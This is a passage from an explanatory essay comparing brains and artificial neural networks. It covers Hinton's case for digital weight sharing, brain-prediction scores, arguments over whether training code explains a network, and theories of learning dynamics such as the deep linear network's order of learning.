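Hinton's main argument is that a brain's knowledge can't be copied directly. It depends on the peculiarities of that brain's neurons, so it dies with them, and teaching it to another brain is slow. According to the abstract of his May 2023 lecture, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), identical copies of a digital network can learn from different data and then average their weight changes. The abstract for a 2025 lecture, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, describes digital networks as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing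 information".

Averaging works because training already averages the gradients within each batch. If two copies of a network each processed one example and then both applied the average of their gradients, the result would be exactly the same as if one network had processed both examples. Large training runs divide their batches among many processors in this way.

The copies have to stay synchronized, though. Suppose two copies of the two-weight chain train separately, and one ends with weights of 0.5 and 2 while the other ends with 2 and 0.5. Each copy multiplies its input by 1, but averaging their weights gives 1.25 and 1.25, which multiply the input by about 1.56, so the average is worse than either copy. OhmyNews raises a related objection, that copies serving different users could produce conflicting updates with no simple way to reconcile them. Hinton's argument therefore describes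 training well, but not a population of deployed chatbots that instantly learn from one another.

In an extract from his CBS interview reposted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton also argues that a chatbot knows far more than a person despite having far fewer connections, which suggests it has a better way of getting knowledge into them. But the chatbot has also read thousands of lifetimes' worth of text. On the same CBMM panel, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution. Children learn more per word. *How AI Can Learn Better* (Nickl, 2026) reports that the neuroscientist Benjamin Grewe still looks to biology for improvements because current AI does not learn very efficiently.

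Backpropagation also succeeds at large scale partly because of the hardware. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that current processors are built for large batches of dense arithmetic, which suits backpropagation, and handle sparse, local updates less efficiently. A learning rule that works well in neurons could therefore look worse than it is when tested on these machines.

Nor is it settled that the brain does something different. Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, address the objection that neurons cannot send negative errors or switch between exciting and inhibiting. They represent each signed quantity with a pair of channels. For example, an error signal of −0.3 becomes activity of 0 in the positive channel and 0.3 in the negative one. Each synapse then changes by

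Δw = η × incoming activity × (positive channel − negative channel)

They prove that this can reproduce the backpropagation update exactly. The proof assumes that the forward and feedback weights match, so it does not fully solve the weight transport problem.

### What a brain-prediction score measures

Comparing brain activity with network activity seems to offer a way around this uncertainty. Researchers show the same images or sentences to a person or animal and to a network. They fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to each recorded brain response, then test the prediction on new images or sentences. The score is usually the share of explainable variation that the network predicts, where "explainable" excludes noise that differs between repeated recordings.

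Some artificial networks predict brain activity well. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise objects predicted about half of the explainable variation in neural activity in a high-level visual area of monkeys. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language models predicted nearly all of the explainable variation in some brain recordings of people reading sentences. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) cites similar successes in many other brain areas.

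Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2022 that such scores are poor evidence of a shared mechanism, because many properties occur together in natural images. Most pictures of cats show both fur and shape, so a network that recognises cats by their fur could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to their shape. They wanted experiments that separate such properties, and argued that the networks fail to reproduce many well-known findings about human vision in such experiments.

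In their replies, several groups of researchers accepted that networks differ from people but rejected the broader conclusion. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of one network does not refute the others. James DiCarlo and colleagues replied that a theory of vision has to make predictions for any image, and that researchers can add psychological experiments to the existing tests. Both groups defend the networks as models to be improved, without treating a high score as sufficient evidence that a network works like the brain.

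In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues found a further problem with scores for language when they re-examined several widely used datasets. Earlier studies had randomly split neighbouring sentences between the fitting and test data. With this split, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the brain recordings better than language models did. They also found that sentence length and position explained why untrained models had scored surprisingly well.

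Even a valid brain-similarity score may reflect only part of what a model can do. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed language models of eight sizes through training. The models' similarity to the brain's language areas tracked their command of grammar more closely than their reasoning and world knowledge, both of which kept improving. This makes the score weaker evidence of how a model reasons.

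The fitting step explains why very different networks can score equally well. Suppose a neuron's response is x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two properties of an image. One network has a unit for each property, and another has units for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The fit assigns weights of 1 and 3 to the first network's units and 2 and −1 to the second's, and both predict the neuron perfectly. The score shows that both networks contain the necessary information in an accessible form, but not how they computed it or learned to.

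Networks that learn the same task also tend to need the same information, whatever rule trained them. In 2025, Yuhan Helena Liu and colleagues compared backpropagation through time with e-prop, a more biologically plausible approximation. When networks trained with the two rules were equally accurate, their activity was about equally similar to recordings from animals. The architecture and starting weights could affect this similarity more than the learning rule. In modular addition, too, every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based algorithm. Hinton suggests in his Bristol abstract that language models understand language much as people do. They could do so even if their learning rules differ from ours, but similar activity cannot establish either claim.

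### Neuroscience on a known machine

In a 2017 paper, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understood completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Removing any one of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while removing any one of a similar number had no effect.

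Some transistors were necessary for only one game. They perform basic operations that aren't specific to that game, though a neuroscientist might have called them the "*Donkey Kong* transistors". The activity of other transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they did not directly control it. The methods found real regularities, but not how the chip is organized into parts such as registers and an arithmetic unit.

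A designed chip differs from a brain in many ways, so methods that fail on the chip may still work on a brain. Lindsay proposes artificial networks as a closer test because, like brains, they learn and spread their processing over many simple units, and because researchers can record and change everything in them. She recommends networks whose mechanisms nobody knows yet, since knowing the answer may guide a researcher towards it. A method passes if it suggests a hypothesis that correctly predicts the result of a new experiment.

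Her paper is mainly a proposal, but it reviews earlier studies that count against two common methods. Strong selectivity in single units mattered little for a network's performance and could even accompany worse performance, as with the class-selective units described earlier. Measures that compare overall activity patterns in two networks also picked up differences unrelated to what the networks computed. Recording more neurons will therefore not be enough for neuroscience without better analysis, and interpretability researchers do not explain a mechanism by finding a selective unit or showing that its removal does damage. The bracket circuit comes closer to Lindsay's standard, because researchers used it to predict an error before they observed it.

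### Borrowing hypotheses and methods

Ideas from artificial networks are most useful to neuroscience when they predict something an experiment can measure. Models of credit assignment led researchers to look for teaching signals that differ between neurons, and Francioni and colleagues found opposite signals in two groups of dendrites. That result would still be valid even if the brain used a learning rule quite unlike backpropagation.

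AI researchers can also borrow methods from neuroscience. Hassabis told the CBMM panel that the main thing AI should now take from neuroscience is its techniques of analysis, and called for about a hundred times more research of this kind. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues recommends a framework by the neuroscientist David Marr, which separates what a system computes, the steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. A cash register and a person may both add, for example, but use different steps and different parts. Researchers have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but this map of the physical parts did not explain the worm's behaviour.

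The same separation is why nobody can infer a model's mechanism from the brain's, or the brain's from a model's. Two systems can compute the same thing in different steps. A researcher who expected a network to add as people do on paper would have searched the modular addition network for carried digits and missed the waves it uses.

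## Whether knowing the learning rule explains what was learned

Engineers know exactly how they trained a network but usually don't know how it works, so some researchers argue that the training is the part worth explaining. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes this argument for both networks and brains. Timothy Lillicrap had helped develop feedback alignment, and Konrad Kording had helped test neuroscience methods on a microprocessor.

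### The argument from compactness

Lillicrap and Kording start from the claim that, at least so far, people have understood a system only when they had a compact description of it. The code that trains an image classifier or a Go program is compact enough to understand. It fits on a few computer screens, students learn how it works in a course, and anyone who understands it can adapt it to a new problem. Researchers have no such description of the trained network. They can inspect all of its millions of weights, but they cannot explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

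More effort may not help, because some tasks seem to have no short solution. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably likely Go games at around 10¹⁶⁰⁰, from 800 moves with 100 options each. A rule that excluded half of these games would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹, and it would take about 5,300 such rules to single out one game. However many good rules a player has learned, the rules they haven't learned still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

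Everyday knowledge is also hard to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a learner has to learn them from the world. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote their paper, attempts to shrink image classifiers had stalled at about 100,000 adjustable numbers, far too many for a person to read.

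In "What does it mean to understand a neural network?", Lillicrap and Kording conclude that the best available explanation of a network is its architecture, objective and learning rule. They conjecture that the same holds for brains, where experience supplies most of the detail, and suggest that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. They also allow that brains may be more modular than networks, and so easier to understand, and that someone may eventually understand a trained image classifier.

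### What the code leaves open

The training code alone does not determine the network, because the same code produces a different network from different data. A description that includes the data avoids this problem but is no longer compact. DeepSeek's larger model had about 20 training tokens for every weight, so its code and data together are longer than the list of its weights. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can communicate the data in a meaningful way. That leaves the code, which can explain only what networks trained with it have in common.

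Even with the same code and data, what a network learns can depend on chance. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares nine copies of Pythia, an open language model with 410 million weights, that differ only in their random seed. Two copies had loss spikes during training, and their final predictions differed from those of the other seven much more than those seven differed from one another.

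Chance affects some features of a trained network more than others. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports "an astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale structure of four small models with different seeds. Noise during training can also erase part of the influence of the starting weights, according to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026). In the modular addition networks, the training procedure reliably produced waves, but the starting weights determined which frequency each unit learned.

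A learning rule also cannot explain why a model answers one question correctly and a similar one wrongly, since the same rule produced both answers. The explanation has to come from something that differs between the two cases, such as the features each question activates or the training examples that covered it.

Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, borrow a stricter test of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman. People understand a set of equations if they can say something about the solutions without solving them. By this test, knowing the training code is not enough if the only way to find out what it produces is to run it. The researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code knew what they were training it to do, but the change in its general behavior still surprised them.

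Compactness may be the wrong test of an explanation. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws, while a stenographer could have rewritten the records in shorthand. Both versions are shorter, but only Kepler's laws help us understand the planets.

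Queloz and Beckmann define understanding as having a mental model of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. Such a model makes compression possible, because people don't need to store what they can predict. People prefer especially short principles partly because they have to demonstrate their competence to others and teach it. A network trained only to predict doesn't have to demonstrate or teach its competence, so it can become competent in a form that nobody can read. On this view, training code is easy to teach because it is short, but how much it explains depends on what it allows people to predict.

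### Long lists of facts and short procedures

A simple procedure may use knowledge that nobody can compress. No principle implies that Dallas is in Texas or that Austin is the capital, but one route that researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku combines these facts in two steps, from city to state and from state to capital. The same two steps could work for thousands of other cities, and each new city would add a fact without making the procedure longer.

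Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make a similar division between a rule and what it leaves unexplained. They treat learning as a search for the lowest total of

bits to describe the rule + bits to describe the data, given the rule

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per example unexplained, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.3. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut has the lower total, at 600 bits against 1,400. With 10,000 examples, the better rule has the lower total, at 4,100 bits against 5,100. In experiments on partly artificial data, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the order this theory predicts.

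The theory also partly supports Lillicrap and Kording. With trillions of tokens, even a very complicated rule is worth learning if it helps a little on each example, so a large language model may have learned procedures that are too long to read. Go may require such a procedure. A short program can search through possible moves, but there seems to be no short description of how to evaluate a position.

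Lillicrap and Kording would change their minds if there were a useful "intermediate language" that let programmers write a capable network without training it. They saw no such language in 2019. Since then, He et al. have come close for modular addition, building working networks from the formulas for the waves. At least some trained networks therefore have a readable description, though nobody can write a language model this way.

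Existing descriptions of language models are also not unique. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, only about half to three quarters of an autoencoder's features had a match in every larger autoencoder. A description that changes with the autoencoder's size is useful for particular investigations, but it is not yet enough to build a model from.

### Natural selection and the eye

Hinton's comparison of a learning algorithm to evolution suggests a way to test these claims. Natural selection explains why animals have eyes, since animals that could see left more offspring. It does not explain how an eye forms an image; for that we need optics and the anatomy of the lens and retina. A person could understand either explanation without knowing the other.

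History does explain some features of the eye that we would not expect from its function. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light receptors and leave through a gap in the retina, which creates a blind spot. An octopus's eye also focuses light with a lens but has no blind spot, because its nerve fibres run behind the receptors. The class-selective units in image classifiers, left over from early training, may be similar.

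*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the position paper on training dynamics mentioned earlier, gives an example of evolutionary theory leading to a prediction. In 1862, Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that kept its nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar must live there, and naturalists found one about four decades later. But Darwin could not have predicted the length of the tongue from natural selection alone, because he also needed to know the shape of the flower and how pollination works.

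Biologists can also compare what evolved with alternatives that would have worked. Gao and Ganguli describe research on the network that controls cell division in yeast. An astronomical number of networks could produce the same cycle of division, but only 3% of them are more robust to disturbance than the real one, which suggests that evolution favoured robustness. They propose a similar study of all the neural networks that can solve a given task. Properties that all of them share probably follow from the task, and properties that vary may be accidents of learning. Neural network researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can repeat a training run with one thing changed.

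### A mechanics of learning

Knowing a learning rule is different from having a theory of what it does. Simon and colleagues expect such a theory and call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with the physics of moving objects. It would predict overall properties of training, such as the loss or the order in which a network learns things, without following every weight. They give five lines of evidence that it is possible.

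Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. Other networks become simpler in the limit of infinitely many units per layer, where only the overall distribution of units matters. By studying such limits, researchers found two kinds of training, "lazy" and "rich". In one demonstration, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied the output by 30, training was lazy, and the weights barely moved although the loss fell. When they multiplied it by 0.1, training was rich, and the weights grew and gathered around the directions used by the three units.

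Some measurements of large networks follow simple laws, such as loss on new data falling as a power of the amount of computation, training data or weights. Theory can also separate the effects of training settings, so that engineers can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Different systems also often behave alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

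These results differ in how much they explain. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) notes that a law relating loss to size may summarize the measurements without fully explaining what causes them. A theorem about lazy training can likewise explain why a very wide network reaches a low loss without explaining how it learns features.

### The order in which a deep linear network learns

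The deep linear network is the easiest case to check by hand. It has no nonlinear activation function, so a single layer could compute the same function, but training it is still complicated because the weights of successive layers multiply each other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves its whole course of training exactly for certain starting weights. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses that solution to study how children learn categories.

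Their example is a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, the two animals move and the two plants have roots. Each also has one property the others lack: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits a table of these properties into independent patterns and gives each one a strength s.

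Each pattern then behaves like the chain of two weights used to explain backpropagation, with s as the target. If the two weights start out equal and their product is u, gradient descent changes u at the rate

du/dt = 2ηu(s − u)

where η is the step size and t counts passes through the data. Progress is slow at first, because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight and both are tiny. The product then rises quickly and levels off at s. If it starts at a small value u₀, it reaches half of s after about

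t = ln(s/u₀) / (2ηs)

passes, so the network learns stronger patterns sooner. The table uses a step size of 0.01 and a u₀ of 0.001.

| Pattern | Strength s | Passes until half learned, two layers | Passes until half learned, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| what all four share | 2.65 | 149 | 69 |
| animals or plants | 1.73 | 215 | 69 |
| canary or salmon | 1.00 | 345 | 69 |
| oak or rose | 1.00 | 345 | 69 |

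The network learns to separate animals from plants well before it separates the canary from the salmon, as children tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones. A network with a single layer learns all four patterns at the same time. The order therefore depends on the network's depth as well as the data, although both networks end up computing the same function.

The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. After about 260 passes, the two-layer network represents salmon and canaries as animals but hardly distinguishes them, so its prediction that a salmon can fly rises to about 0.38. The prediction returns to zero as the network learns the difference. Children also temporarily believe things nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. A single-layer network never makes this kind of mistake.

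In simulations, networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely. A network with a nonlinear activation function did too, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem. Researchers have since applied the approach to more realistic cases. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses a simplified model of how language models are trained, and *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) compares its theory with concepts from vision and language.

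Biderman and colleagues describe a similar order in OpenFold, a much larger network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Early in training, its predictions resembled flattened versions of the final shapes, and it seemed to learn the dimensions of space one after another. It is not clear which existing theory, if any, would have predicted this.

The linear theory passes Feynman's test, because anyone with the table of properties can work out the order of learning without training a network. But Saxe and colleagues show that their solution determines the hidden layer only up to an arbitrary rotation, so a given unit could respond to any mixture of the patterns. Even an exact theory of learning can therefore predict what a network will have learned at each stage without predicting what any one unit will do.

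### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues want theories about the model properties people care about, such as bias and memorization. They object to correcting a model's behaviour after training without finding out how it arose. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied without changing the model.

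They propose to measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before training ends, change course during training if the property is undesirable, and eventually design a training procedure that reliably produces the properties they want.

Researchers can already predict a model's loss well, but they are less able to predict its other properties. One group expected language models to memorize more of the text that appeared late in training. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods found one. Nobody can yet reliably predict, without training a large model, which passages it will memorize.

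Interventions during training can show what causes a new ability. Chen and colleagues noticed that language models suddenly developed an internal representation of sentence structure shortly before their grammar improved. They then changed when this representation appeared and confirmed that it led to the improvement. They could not have shown this by studying only the finished model.

Of the three abilities, design is the furthest from being achieved. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they work in it. Matching those proportions in the training data does not achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does. They add that all three abilities are signs of understanding, not the goal itself, because someone could fit a curve to past runs, or find a good procedure by trial and error, without knowing why either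 works.

### Different questions and real disagreements

Some of the apparent conflict between these approaches disappears once their questions are separated.

| Question | What answers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How could someone build another network with this ability? | architecture, objective, learning rule and data | the code and data for a Go program |
| What do networks trained this way tend to learn, and in what order? | a theory of training | animals and plants before canaries and salmon |
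| Why did this run produce this mechanism? | the history of the run, compared with other runs | the starting weights that favoured one frequency |
| How does this network get from this input to this output? | the mechanism | from Dallas to Texas to Austin |

Lillicrap and Kording regard the training procedure as the part that people already understand, while Simon and colleagues regard it as the part that most needs a theory, since engineers found their methods largely by trial and error. Both can be right, because each line of the code is easy to understand but the result of running it millions of times is not.

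They also draw opposite lessons from the physics of gases. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well without tracking every atom, and Simon and colleagues hope for similar summaries of networks. Lillicrap and Kording counter this kind of argument by saying that atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and keep traces of a lifetime. So far, such summaries work for predicting the average loss, where individual differences largely cancel out, but they would not reveal what a network has learned about balloons.

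Researchers also disagree about who needs to understand the networks. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a future AI might understand networks that people never could. Biderman and colleagues object to leaving the science to automated systems, because faster progress on models would not give people control over them if nobody could anticipate their failures. Simon and colleagues expect humans and AI to develop the theory together, and argue that people need a version they can read to oversee AI systems.

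Biderman and colleagues also think that asking why a model gave a certain output for a certain input has limited scientific value, though they accept that companies find the answer useful. They prefer explanations that apply to every model a training process could produce. Simon and colleagues are more favourable to research on individual mechanisms, comparing it to biology and their own theory to physics. The choice between these kinds of explanation matters most when one model behaves unlike the others. Someone studying the average training run could treat the two unusual copies of Pythia as noise, but a company that had released one of them would need to know what that copy does.
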